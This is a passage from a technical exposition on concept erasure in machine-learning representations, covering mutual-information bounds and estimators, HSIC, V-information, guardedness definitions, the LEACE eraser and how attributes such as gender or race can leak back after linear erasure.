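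I(X';Z) ≤ I(X';X) ≤ r²/(2σ² ln 2)

With r = 1 and σ = 10, the leakage is at most 0.0072 bits, and no observer can predict a balanced yes-or-no attribute with more than 55% accuracy. The same bound applies to the label of a legitimate task, so this much noise also makes the vectors nearly useless.

Even with finite support or smoothness, a sample can't establish that the leakage is exactly zero. An eraser might work perfectly except on one record in a million, which it passes on unchanged. A sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing no such record. An auditor can establish at most that the leakage is below some positive tolerance.

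### Estimators and their limits

Some researchers estimate mutual information by training a neural network to distinguish real pairs (x', z) from pairs made by shuffling the attributes across records. If X' and Z are independent, shuffling does not change the distribution of pairs, so the network has nothing to learn.

Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) gives each pair in a batch of N a positive score f and computes

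(1/N) Σᵢ log [ f(x'ᵢ, zᵢ) / ((1/N) Σⱼ f(x'ᵢ, zⱼ)) ]

The sum in the denominator includes f(x'ᵢ, zᵢ) itself, so the fraction can't exceed N and the estimate can't exceed log N. With a batch of 128, that limit is 7 bits. The limit matters for two views of the same scene, which may share hundreds of bits, but not for an attribute whose entropy is 1 bit.

The NWJ estimator, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, has no such ceiling, but its estimates can vary widely. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that even with an ideal network its variance is at least (eᴵ − 1)/n, where n is the number of samples and I is the true mutual information in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). With 10,000 samples and a true value of 20 bits, the standard deviation is at least 15 bits. The minimum standard deviation falls to 0.001 bits when the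 true value is 0.01 bits, and to zero when the true value is zero.

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove a limit for every method that computes a lower bound on mutual information from samples without assumptions about the distribution. If the bound is correct at least 99% of the time for every distribution, then at least 96% of the time it will be no more than 2 ln N + 5 nats, given N ≥ 50 samples. For 10,000 samples this limit is 34 bits, about enough to identify one person among everyone alive. The proof counts coincidences, as the random-label argument does. A sample in which no rare value occurs twice could have come from a distribution with only a few times N² values, which has modest entropy. In a related setting, where one of two distributions is known exactly and the other only through samples, they show that a lower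 bound on the divergence between them is limited to ln N.

These limits do not prevent an auditor from measuring leakage near zero. They matter more for measuring I(X';X), the information an eraser keeps, because it can be large. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch et al., 2019) concludes that a tight lower bound needs a sample size that grows exponentially with the mutual information.

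The choice of estimator matters when mutual information is near zero. When Song and Ermon tested several estimators on independent image data, CPC and similar methods correctly returned about zero, while a method that fitted a separate model to each distribution did not. But CPC and NWJ estimate lower bounds, so an estimate of zero is no better evidence of removal than a failed probe.

### A kernel measure of dependence

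Many nonlinear erasers, including the Obliviator of Akbari and colleagues, reduce a different quantity, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It measures whether records with similar vectors tend to have the same attribute. A kernel k(x, y) gives the similarity of two vectors, for example exp(−‖x − y‖²/τ²), where τ sets how near two vectors must be to count as similar. A second kernel compares attributes and can simply be 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For n records, let K and L be the n-by-n tables of these similarities. The usual estimate is

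HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

where H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ subtracts the averages of rows and columns (here I is the identity matrix and 1 a column of ones). The trace adds up the products of corresponding entries in the two centred tables, so HSIC is a covariance between similarity of vectors and sameness of attribute.

A kernel is also an inner product of feature vectors, k(x, y) = φ(x)·φ(y), which may have infinitely many entries. For a balanced yes-or-no attribute, the population value of HSIC is one eighth of the squared distance between the two groups' mean feature vectors. If the kernel is the plain inner product, φ(x) is x itself, so HSIC is zero whenever the groups have equal means. This happens in the earlier example of four points (±1, ±1) with Z the sign of X₁X₂. For the same points, the Gaussian kernel with τ = 2 gives an HSIC of 0.05.

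Statisticians call a kernel characteristic if two different distributions always have different mean feature vectors. With characteristic kernels, a population HSIC of zero means that the groups have identical distributions, so I(X';Z) = 0. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic because its mean feature vector amounts to a blurred copy of the distribution, and the blurring weakens fine detail but never removes it completely.

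A small positive HSIC does not imply small mutual information. Multiplying the four points by 0.1 lowers the HSIC with the same kernel from 0.05 to 0.00001, but the mutual information remains 1 bit. Simai and colleagues use such rescaling to prove that distributions with different mutual information can have the same HSIC. In their eraser, they scale every vector to the same length before computing HSIC, so that training can't lower the penalty just by shrinking the vectors.

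A finite sample can also hide dependence. In the random-label example with τ = 0.1, the population HSIC is about 5 × 10⁻¹³. The estimate from 10,000 points would average about 4 × 10⁻⁵ even if X' and Z were independent, so the real dependence is far too weak to detect. Akbari and colleagues acknowledge that estimating HSIC from a finite sample requires assuming that any dependence is smooth.

A permutation test checks whether an estimate is larger than chance would produce. It shuffles the attributes among the records many times, recomputes HSIC each time, and rejects independence if the original value is among the highest 5%. As Berrett and colleagues explain, shuffling keeps false alarms at the chosen rate for any sample size and distribution. A rejection is therefore good evidence of leakage, but a failure to reject may only mean that the sample was too small or the kernel unsuitable.

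### An autoencoder trained for independence

Simai and colleagues train two networks together. An encoder turns X into the erased vector X', and a decoder estimates X from X' and the true attribute Z. Because the decoder receives Z separately, X' doesn't need to contain it. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a weight times the HSIC between X' and Z. In the four-point example, a perfect encoder could keep X₁, and the decoder would recover X₂ by multiplying X₁ by Z.

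Their theorem concerns a trained pair with perfect reconstruction and exact independence of X' and Z. By the bound in the previous section, an X' that is independent of Z can keep at most H(X|Z) bits about X. Perfect reconstruction means that X' and Z together determine X, so X' keeps all of those bits. Simai and colleagues define perfect nonlinear guardedness as independence together with this maximum, so the two conditions are sufficient for it. The theorem also assumes that Z and an unobserved factor U, which is independent of Z, determine X, and that no two combinations of Z and U give the same X. Biographies fit this assumption poorly because profession and gender are correlated. When a simulation made U increasingly dependent on the attribute, a probe for the attribute stayed at chance, and the encoder gradually lost the part of U that was tied to the attribute.

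Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training may not achieve the independence the theorem assumes. They prove a bound on how much of U survives when reconstruction is imperfect. They give no such bound on how much of Z remains when the HSIC is small but not zero.

What remains has to be measured. On vectors that BERT computed from short biographies, a probe predicted gender with about 56% accuracy after the erasure, and a classifier predicted profession with about 74%. With vectors from LLaMA, at the setting they compare with other erasers, the figures were about 63% and 81%. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.7%. They also attacked the erased BERT vectors with other kinds of probe, both for biographies and for two sets of tweets whose race labels come from the writers' dialect:

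| Data and attribute | Most common value | Four-layer network | Support vector machine | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, gender | 53.7% | 55.6% | 54.3% | 56.8% |
| Tweets labelled for mentions, race | 50.1% | 52.9% | 56.0% | 57.3% |
| Tweets labelled for sentiment, race | 63.1% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 62.4% |

On the tweets labelled for mentions, the nearest-neighbour probe, which predicts from the most similar known vectors, reached 57.3% accuracy, and the network reached 52.9%. For a balanced attribute, and ignoring sampling error, the first accuracy implies at least 0.015 bits of leakage and the second at least 0.002. An auditor who used only the network would have established about a sixth as much leakage.

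Simai and colleagues then ran permutation tests on held-out tweets, using HSIC and 20 separate subsamples of each size. A test at the 5% level should reject independence in about one of 20 subsamples if the eraser is perfect. For the original BERT vectors it rejected independence in all 20, even with 1,000 tweets each. For the erased vectors the number of rejections depended on the sample size:

| Tweets per subsample | Labelled for mentions | Labelled for sentiment |
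|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the erased vectors were independent of race, ten or more rejections out of 20 would occur about one time in a hundred million, so some information about race remains in both sets. The HSIC had fallen at least 84-fold on the first set and 67-fold on the second, but those ratios can't be converted into bits. The tests use the same measure of dependence that the encoder learned to reduce, so they could miss any dependence that the training penalty missed. An auditor who tested only 1,000 tweets at a time would have found no sign of dependence in any of the 40 subsamples.

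## Information that a limited observer can use

A sample can't show that an attribute is hidden from an observer who happens to know the random labels of a trillion cells. Many claims of removal don't need to cover that observer, because only limited observers, such as linear classifiers or small neural networks, will ever process the vectors. V-information, which Xu and colleagues introduced, measures how much these limited observers can learn about the attribute from the vectors.

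### The definition

Each member f of the observer class V is a rule for making forecasts. After seeing a vector x, it gives each value z of the attribute a probability f(z|x). It also has a forecast f(z) for an observer who sees nothing. The two V-entropies are the lowest expected log losses in the class, with and without the vector:

H_V(Z|X) = inf E[−log₂ f(z|x)]

H_V(Z) = inf E[−log₂ f(z)]

Here inf, the infimum over all f in V, is the value that the losses can approach, even if no member of V quite reaches it. V-information is the difference:

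I_V(X→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|X)

The class V must satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. If any member of V can output a given distribution, V must also contain a member that outputs that distribution for every x and when there is no x. An observer who sees the vector can therefore always ignore it. Most classifiers meet the condition. *Conditional probing* (2021) explains that a neural network's output doesn't depend on an input whose weights are zero.

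A linear classifier without an intercept doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose Z is +1 for 90% of people, and X is +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of Z. An observer who sees nothing forecasts a 0.9 probability that Z is +1, with an average loss of 0.47 bits. Given x, the classifier must use the score wx. Since x is positive as often as negative, the best w is zero, so the forecast is 0.5 and the loss is 1 bit. The calculated information in X is then 0.47 − 1 = −0.53 bits.

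In practice, an auditor can easily overestimate a leak by using the wrong baseline. If an attribute is split 90 to 10, a probe that has learned only this split has a loss of 0.47 bits. An auditor who compares that loss with the 1 bit of a fair coin flip would report a leak of 0.53 bits, even if the vectors are independent of the attribute.

*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that the subtraction also requires finite entropies. If every member of V put probability 1 on a single value, any constant forecast of a fair coin would have infinite expected loss. The paper also points out that V-information describes the best predictor in V, which may be much better than the one deployed. That is the right predictor to consider when claiming removal, because the claim must hold even for the best observer in V.

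### The product example again

In the earlier example, X₁ and X₂ are independent fair signs and Z is the sign of their product. The entropy of Z is 1 bit. Both classes of observers considered here can assign probability one half to each value of Z without seeing any input, so H_V(Z) is also 1 bit for both.

For linear observers, no choice of weights brings the loss below 1 bit. H_V(Z|X) is therefore 1 bit too, and I_V(X→Z) is 0.

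Now let the observers add a multiple of the product to their score:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₁x₂

With w₃ = 5 and the other weights at zero, the forecast gives the correct value a probability of 0.993 at every point, and the loss is 0.01 bits. With w₃ = 10, the loss is 0.00007 bits. No finite weight makes the loss exactly zero, but it approaches zero as w₃ grows, so H_V(Z|X) is 0 and I_V(X→Z) is 1 bit.

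### Properties

V-information is never negative, because optional ignorance allows an observer who sees x to make the same forecast that would be best for an observer who sees nothing.

V-information is zero when X and Z are independent. Knowing x then does not help predict z, so the forecast for any particular x has an expected loss of at least H_V(Z), the expected loss of the best constant forecast. The average loss over all x is therefore also at least H_V(Z).

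If V contains every function, V-information equals mutual information. The expected loss of any f exceeds H(Z|X) by the average divergence between p(z|x) and f(z|x). This divergence is zero when f(z|x) equals p(z|x), so the lowest expected loss is H(Z|X).

Unlike mutual information, V-information can depend on which variable is used to predict the other. Let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let Z be X². A linear classifier gets no information about Z from X, because the mean of X is 0 whether Z is 0 or 1. But a linear classifier that predicts X from Z gets 0.92 bits, which is all the mutual information between them, because Z shows whether X is 0. Xu and colleagues mention a more extreme case from cryptography, one-way functions, which are easy to compute but, cryptographers assume, infeasible to reverse. Claims of removal concern only how well the attribute can be predicted from the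 vector.

Computation can increase V-information but, by the data processing inequality, not mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of encrypted messages. Someone with unlimited computing power could work out the plain text from the encrypted text, so both have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic. But a text classifier can use almost none of that information until the message is decrypted.

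In the product example, too, replacing (x₁, x₂) with (x₁x₂, x₂) raises the V-information available to linear observers from 0 to 1 bit. The mutual information with Z stays at 1 bit, because multiplying the two new numbers recovers x₁. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) make a related point about comparing models in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, which is that two representations may look different to a limited observer and identical to a more capable one.

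Applying a function t to X cannot increase its V-information if, for every f in V, the composition f∘t is also in V. This is because the observer can already compute f(t(X)) from X. For example, a linear observer gains no usable information from a rotation or any other linear map.

Xu and colleagues also note that V-entropies don't generally obey the chain rule. The limits on what a strictly erased representation can keep came from that rule, and they fail here. In the earlier example, a label is A for 90% of women and 10% of men, and no prediction from a strictly erased vector can be right more than 60% of the time. Suppose instead that the eraser only has to stop linear observers, and outputs a single number:

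| | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +1 (90% of women) | −9 (10% of women) |
| Men | +9 (10% of men) | −1 (90% of men) |

Both gender groups have mean 0, so by the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, the number gives linear observers no V-information about gender. A linear classifier can still predict the label perfectly, because the number is positive exactly when the label is A.

### When it is a lower bound on mutual information

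A restricted observer can't do better than an unrestricted one, so H_V(Z|X) is at least H(Z|X). If H_V(Z) equals H(Z), it follows that

I_V(X→Z) ≤ I(X;Z)

The two entropies are equal when V contains a constant forecast that gives each value of the attribute its probability in the population. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck* that families of classifiers usually contain one. Most classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities, and when all the weights are zero, the intercepts can produce any constant distribution. When V contains this forecast, enlarging V never lowers the V-information.

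V-information, though, is in general neither a lower nor an upper bound on mutual information, as *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) states. Suppose observers can assign only the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a kind of restriction that Ravfogel and colleagues use in one of their theorems. If Z is a fair coin, an observer who sees nothing has to put 0.9 on one side, which gives an average log loss of 1.74 bits. If X reveals Z, an observer who sees X can put 0.9 on the correct side every time, which gives a loss of 0.15 bits. The V-information is the difference, about 1.6 bits, while the mutual information equals the coin's entropy of 1 bit.

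The excess arises because the observer's blind forecast is poor. When she sees X, her forecasts average to one half, the true base rate, but without X she cannot forecast one half. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, prove that a certain condition rules this out for a closely related measure. The bound holds if the blind forecast is at least as close to the base rate, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, as the average of the informed forecasts. When the bound fails, positive V-information still implies that X and Z are dependent, but the number of bits may be far too high.

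For a numerical attribute such as age, the V-information can depend on the units. Xu and colleagues show that when V contains linear regressions that forecast a normal distribution with a fixed variance of 1/2, the V-information in nats is R² times the variance of the attribute, where R² is the share of that variance the regression explains. Suppose R² is 0.1 and ages have a standard deviation of 20 years. The V-information is 40 nats if the data record age in years and 0.4 nats if they record it in decades. For jointly normal data, the mutual information is 0.05 nats in either case. A tolerance for leakage therefore means little with this class unless it also specifies the units. The units cancel if the observer may also choose the variance.

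### Guardedness

Ravfogel and colleagues define removal in terms of V-information. An eraser h ε-guards X against the observers in V if

I_V(h(X)→Z) < ε

If V can match the base rate, guardedness against V implies guardedness, with the same ε, against every smaller class that can also match it. Ravfogel and colleagues distinguish guardedness, which concerns the whole population, from an empirical version that concerns only the records in a dataset. They leave open how closely the two agree.

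The definition also clarifies what adversarial training does. If the adversary is a network ending in a softmax, H_V(Z) is the entropy of Z, which the eraser can't change. Maximising the adversary's lowest possible loss is therefore the same as minimising the V-information, where V is the set of all networks of the adversary's design. Xu and colleagues show that several earlier methods for fair representations have this objective, but they also find that the protection often fails against networks of other designs.

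Even if V contains only classifiers with the same design as the adversary, the adversary in a training run is just one member of V, and perhaps not a good one. This may be why Elazar and Goldberg's newly trained classifier could still predict race after their adversary's accuracy had ended at chance.

### Log loss and accuracy can disagree

In the four-point example, a linear rule was right three times out of four although linear observers had no V-information. Ravfogel and colleagues give a more extreme case, with a balanced attribute and a classifier that always gives the correct value a probability of 1/2 + Δ. It is right every time, but its log loss is

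−log₂(1/2 + Δ) = 1 − log₂(1 + 2Δ)

With Δ = 0.01, it improves on a coin flip by only 0.029 bits, and the improvement shrinks to nothing as Δ does.

However, V-information depends on the best classifier in V, and this is only one of them. If V contains all linear classifiers, it includes one with the same weights scaled up, which makes the same guesses with more confidence. Its loss is near zero, so the V-information is 1 bit. The example works only if V limits the observers' confidence, for instance by limiting their weights. Suppose Z is +1 or −1, the erased representation is the single number 0.01 × Z, and no weight may exceed 1. The observer can then assign the correct value of Z a probability of at most 0.5025, so the V-information is only 0.007 bits, even though the observer can identify Z every time. With such a limit, an eraser could pass a V-information test just by shrinking the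 vectors.

The two measures still disagree when the limit on weights is removed. In the table of women and men above, linear observers have zero V-information about gender, but the linear rule "guess woman if the number is positive" is right for 90% of people. As in the four-point example, a forecast that follows the rule loses at least as much on its few mistakes as it gains on everyone else. The earlier limit on accuracy doesn't apply because it requires low mutual information, and here the mutual information is 1 bit.

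Ravfogel and colleagues therefore propose a second definition, based on accuracy. The eraser ε-guards the attribute in this sense if the best accuracy that observers in V can reach with the erased vector, minus the best they can reach without it, is below ε.

For a balanced attribute, this also limits how differently a linear yes-or-no classifier trained on the erased vectors can treat the two groups. Suppose it says yes to a share p of women and a share q of men. Anyone can use its answer as a guess at gender, and that guess (or its reverse) is right with probability

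1/2 + |p − q|/2

Since the guess is a linear rule, its advantage over chance is below ε, so p and q differ by less than 2ε. If ε is 0.01, they differ by less than two percentage points. This holds even if most people with a given label belong to one group.

Accuracy can miss leaks that log loss detects. Suppose 10% of a population has a disease, and the erased vector shows which half of the population has no cases. In the other half, 20% have the disease. "Healthy" is the best guess for everyone, with or without the vector, so the accuracy advantage is zero. The vector still carries 0.11 bits about the disease, and an insurer could use it to charge half the population more. An auditor should therefore check both accuracy and log loss.

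### Estimating V-information from a sample

To estimate V-information, an auditor replaces the expectations with averages over n records and looks for the members of V with the lowest average loss. Xu and colleagues bound the error of this estimate for classes whose log-probabilities all lie between −B and B. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate differs from the true V-information by at most

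4Rₙ + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/n)

Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity of the class, a measure of how well the class can fit noise. Its definition gives each record a random sign, +1 or −1, multiplies each log-probability by its record's sign, and averages the products. Rₙ is the expected size of the largest average that any member of V can reach. For simple classes, Rₙ typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as the second term does.

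For linear classifiers, one can bound Rₙ using the lengths of the weights and vectors, whatever the number of coordinates, which is an advantage over histograms. In the example with a trillion random labels, an auditor with enough records can also show that linear observers learn almost nothing from the data, because V doesn't contain the function that returns the labels.

At ordinary sample sizes, however, the guarantee is weak. For vectors of length 1 and linear classifiers whose weights and intercept together have length at most 5, forecasts range from about 0.001 to 0.999. With a standard bound on Rₙ, the formula gives a margin of about 140/√n bits at 95% confidence. For 10,000 records that is 1.4 bits, more than the entropy of any yes-or-no attribute. A margin of 0.01 bits requires about 200 million records. If the weights are unbounded, B is too, and the theorem doesn't apply.

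The actual error is usually much smaller than this, but the estimate tends to be too high. Ghosh and Motani (2025), in *Ordered V-information Growth*, show that this happens even for simple classes such as shallow neural networks. The auditor chooses the member of V that fits the sample best, and it fits partly by chance. If the vectors are independent of the attribute, a linear classifier with d weights, fitted to n records, appears to gain roughly d/(2n) nats. For vectors of 768 numbers and 10,000 records, that is about 0.06 bits. With only 1,000 records, a linear classifier can almost always separate two groups chosen at random, so the estimate for a balanced attribute is a full bit.

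Ghosh and Motani correct for this by subtracting the estimate that the same procedure gives for independent pairs. This correction can subtract too much when the class is complex. In the example with 1,000 records, it would subtract 1 bit from an estimate that cannot exceed 1 bit, so the result would show no leakage even if one coordinate directly encoded the person's gender. They therefore repeat the calculation for a series of increasingly complex classes and take the largest result.

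Another approach is to fit the classifier on some records and measure its loss on others. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) does this with two models, one that is given the input and one that isn't, and assumes the dataset is large enough for sampling error to be negligible. This approach tends to underestimate the leakage instead, because a classifier fitted to a finite sample is no better than the best member of V and usually somewhat worse.

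If the base rate is known, the true V-information therefore lies, on average, between the estimate from fresh records and the estimate from the records used for fitting. To support a claim of removal, the auditor needs the higher estimate to be small. That estimate is an upper one only if the auditor has found the member of V that best fits the sample. This is straightforward with linear classifiers, because the log loss is convex and fitting can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Training a neural network may stop well short of the best network in its class, and then even the higher estimate may be too low.

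### Finding the best function in the class

V-information limits which functions an observer may use, but not how many labelled examples or how much computing time she may need to find the best one.

Pimentel and Cotterell object that V-information doesn't depend on the amount of data. In their alternative, Bayesian mutual information, the observer starts with a prior over the functions in a class and updates it on N labelled examples. The measure is how much X then improves her forecasts. As N grows, it approaches V-information under fairly general conditions. With few examples it can be negative, because she may learn patterns that arose by chance. In their experiments on grammatical labels, observers with very little data did worse with the long vectors from BERT than with a simple categorical distribution. V-information can thus overstate what someone with a few hundred labelled records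 could learn. This errs on the safe side for a claim of removal, though it may lead an engineer to erase more than necessary. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by also limiting the observer's running time and counting how much she has to learn.

The encrypted messages show why the time needed to find a function matters. The V-information in the encrypted text is close to zero if V contains only ordinary text classifiers. But if V contains every fast program, one of them has the decryption key built in, so it can decrypt each message and classify the plain text. The V-information of the encrypted text is then as high as that of the plain text, although nobody without the key could find that program in a reasonable time.

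## Guarantees against linear observers and what a later classifier can rebuild

There is an exact condition under which a linear observer can learn nothing about the attribute from a representation, and a formula for an eraser that meets it. This guarantee covers only what a weighted sum of the coordinates can show. A classifier later trained on the erased vectors can make the attribute available again, even to a linear observer.

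### Five equivalent conditions

Belrose and colleagues, in *LEACE*, consider an attribute with finitely many values and predictors whose scores are weighted sums of the coordinates plus an intercept. They prove that five conditions are equivalent:

1. The representation linearly guards the attribute: for every convex loss, no other representation would leave linear predictors with a higher minimum loss.
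2. For every convex loss, no linear predictor does better than the best constant one.
3. Every group has the same mean vector.
4. Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with membership of every group (coded as 1 for members and 0 for others).
5. Every linear classifier has statistical parity, in the sense that its average score is the same in every group.

Conditions 1 and 2 are equivalent because the predictor can always make a constant prediction. The worst possible representation is therefore one from which it can do no better.

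To see that equal means imply guardedness, take any linear score s(x) = b + w·x and any convex loss L(s, z). Within a group the value z is fixed, so Jensen's inequality says that the average loss is at least the loss at the average score:

E[L(s(X), z) | Z = z] ≥ L(b + w·m, z)

Here m is the mean vector that all the groups share. Averaging over the groups turns the right-hand side into the expected loss of a predictor that gives everyone the same score, b + w·m. So for every linear predictor, some constant predictor has an expected loss at least as low.

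The converse is easiest to see for log loss and a yes-or-no attribute coded as 0 or 1. At the best constant forecast, where all weights are zero, the gradient of the expected loss (in nats) with respect to the weights is −Cov(X,Z). If the covariance isn't zero, a small step in its direction lowers the loss, so the constant forecast is not the best linear one. The covariance equals p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀), where p is the share of people with Z = 1 and m₁ and m₀ are the means of X in the groups with Z = 1 and Z = 0, so it is zero exactly when the means are equal.

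Condition 5 is weaker than its name suggests. Fairness researchers usually take statistical parity to mean that a classifier accepts the same share of each group, whereas this condition concerns average scores. In the earlier table of women and men, the erased vector was a single number with mean 0 in both groups, but it was positive for 90% of women and 10% of men, so a classifier that accepts positive scores would accept women at nine times the rate of men. He, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can have equal group means and still be informative as measured by AUC. In that table, the number predicts "woman" with an AUC of 0.81.

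### The LEACE formula

Many linear erasers give the groups equal means. The one in section one that deletes the component along the line between the two group means does so, for instance. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear eraser that achieves this with the smallest mean squared change to the vectors. Let μ be the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of X. The method has three steps:

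1. Whiten: subtract μ and multiply by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1.
2. Project: keep only the component that lies in the directions correlated with the attribute. For a yes-or-no attribute, this is the line through the two whitened group means.
3. Unwhiten: multiply that component by Σ^(1/2) to return it to the original coordinates, and subtract it from x.

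In one line, with P for the projection in step 2:

h(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

For a yes-or-no attribute, let d = m₁ − m₀ be the difference between the group means. The formula then simplifies to

h(x) = x − c(x) d, where c(x) = dᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / dᵀΣ⁻¹d

The average of c(x) is 1 higher in the first group than in the second, so subtracting c(x)d makes the two group means equal. The simpler eraser also moves vectors along d, but it computes c(x) as if Σ were the identity matrix, so it ignores correlations between coordinates.

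Belrose and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which X₁ and Z are independent, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and X₂ = X₁ + Z. The means of the two groups defined by Z differ only in X₂.

| Z | Original vector | Simpler eraser | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

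The simpler eraser sets X₂ to zero, at a mean squared distance of 2. LEACE replaces X₂ with the part of it that X₁ predicts, at a distance of 1. Belrose and colleagues prove that LEACE makes the smallest change under every distance that comes from an inner product, including ordinary distance, so a user doesn't have to decide which coordinates matter most.

LEACE removes only one direction to erase a yes-or-no attribute, and at most k − 1 to erase an attribute with k values. It removed 17 directions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's vectors. An older method, INLP, repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes the directions the probe uses. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 directions, and a linear probe could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

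Unusually, both erasers in the table also achieve strict removal, because each sends two points with different values of Z to the same place. If we add a third coordinate, X₃ = X₁Z, it has no covariance with Z, X₁ or X₂, so LEACE leaves it unchanged and the four points stay distinct. Z is still unavailable to linear observers, but the product of the first and third coordinates is Z, so the mutual information is 1 bit before and after erasure. Deleting a direction leaves the mutual information unchanged whenever it merges no two points, which is probably the usual case for the hidden states of language models discussed earlier.

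### New records

An engineer has to estimate the means and covariances from a sample. He and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds exactly for the records in that sample, but not automatically for others. A linear probe fitted to the same records with log loss will output a constant and score an AUC of exactly 0.5. This score follows from the formula, so it doesn't show how much the attribute leaks in new records.

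The leak in new records can be estimated for a simple case. Suppose the groups are equally common and normally distributed with the same covariance, and their means were originally far apart. If the eraser is fitted to n records with K coordinates each, sampling error leaves a gap of about √(4K/n) standard deviations between the true group means after erasure. For vectors of 768 numbers and 10,000 records, the gap is 0.55. An observer with enough labelled records could then use a linear rule to predict the attribute with about 61% accuracy. With a million records to fit the eraser, the accuracy falls to 51%. The first case leaks about 0.06 bits, and a linear probe fitted to 10,000 records overstates the information in independent vectors by the same amount. Both errors arise because, with 768 coordinates, the groups differ by chance in many directions.

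### Equal means and unequal variances

Even with perfect estimates, groups with equal means can differ in other ways. Suppose two groups are equally common, and X' is a single number that is normally distributed with mean 0 in both. One group has variance 1 and the other has variance 9. By the theorem, linear observers have zero V-information about the group. The AUC of any linear score is 0.5, because both distributions are symmetric around 0.

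A rule that uses the size of the number does much better. The two densities are equal where

x²/2 − x²/18 = ln 3

which gives |x| = 1.57. Beyond that distance from zero, the group with the larger variance is more likely. The rule "guess variance 9 if |x| is above 1.57" is right for 88% of the first group and 60% of the second, or 74% overall. The mutual information is 0.27 bits, and an observer who may use x² in her score can get all of it, since the true log odds are 4x²/9 − ln 3. (Accuracy and log loss disagree here too. The linear rule "guess variance 9 if x is above 1.57" is right 62% of the time.)

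Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extend the theorem to observers whose scores are polynomials. If the groups have the same moments up to order N, no polynomial of degree N improves on a constant under any convex loss. For log loss, the converse also holds. The proof is the same as before, except that it treats products of coordinates as extra coordinates. To guard against quadratic observers, an eraser therefore has to equalise the groups' covariance matrices as well as their means.

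In the example, doubling every number in the first group and multiplying every number in the second by 2/3 gives both groups variance 4. Because both are normal, their distributions are then identical. But this eraser needs each record's group label as input, and an eraser that uses the label can add information about the attribute.

An eraser can increase mutual information even when it only adjusts means. Suppose two groups are equally common. The first has the values 0 and 1 equally often, and the second has 0 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. The means are 0.5 and 0.75, and the mutual information between value and group is 0.05 bits. If the eraser adds 0.125 to every value in the first group and subtracts 0.125 from every value in the second, the means become equal, so linear observers learn nothing about the group. But the first group now has the values 0.125 and 1.125 and the second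 has −0.125 and 0.875, so each value identifies its group and the mutual information is 1 bit. The data processing inequality doesn't rule out this increase, because the eraser used the group label Z as well as the value X.

Quirke and Belrose observed this effect in trained networks and call it backfiring. They erased information about the object shown in small photographs, then used the area under the learning curve to measure how hard it was for networks to learn to recognise the object. A larger area means slower learning.

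| Network | Unedited images | After LEACE | After the quadratic eraser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain feedforward network | 7.14 | 8.49 | 11.41 |
| ConvNeXt V2, a modern image model | 5.09 | 5.20 | 1.67 |

The quadratic eraser slowed the plain network more than LEACE did, but it made the task far easier for ConvNeXt V2. Quirke and Belrose attribute this to label information that the eraser added to the higher-order statistics. In their experiments with modern architectures, the loss stayed high at first, dropped sharply after about 16 passes through the data, and ended below the loss on unedited images. An eraser that applies the same map to every record can't add information this way, but the one they tested leaves some of the quadratic information in place.

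Much of the information about an attribute that LEACE leaves in real vectors is in differences in variance. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) erased gender, safety and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from the hidden states of 13 language models. After LEACE, a newly trained neural network with one or two small layers still beat always guessing the most common label by an average of 18.6 percentage points across the 39 combinations of model and attribute. When they also deleted the two directions in which the groups' covariances differed most, the average fell to 8.9 points.

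### A later classifier with two answers

If an attribute has been removed only against linear observers, the predictions of a classifier later trained on the erased vectors may still reveal it, even if that classifier is itself linear. People who train such classifiers often assume this cannot happen. The data processing inequality guarantees that it cannot after strict removal.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the assumption holds in one case, where the attribute Z has two values and Ŷ is the yes-or-no answer of a linear classifier that takes X' as input. The theorem covers observers that compute a linear score and give one value of Z a probability of δ if the score is positive and 1 − δ if it is not, with δ fixed. If X' ε-guards Z against these observers, then so does Ŷ.

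In the proof, an observer can use Ŷ in three ways. She can make the same forecast whatever Ŷ is, make the forecast that agrees with it, or make the opposite one. She could already do each of these directly with X', by setting the weights to zero, copying the classifier's weights, or reversing their signs, so Ŷ gives her no new options.

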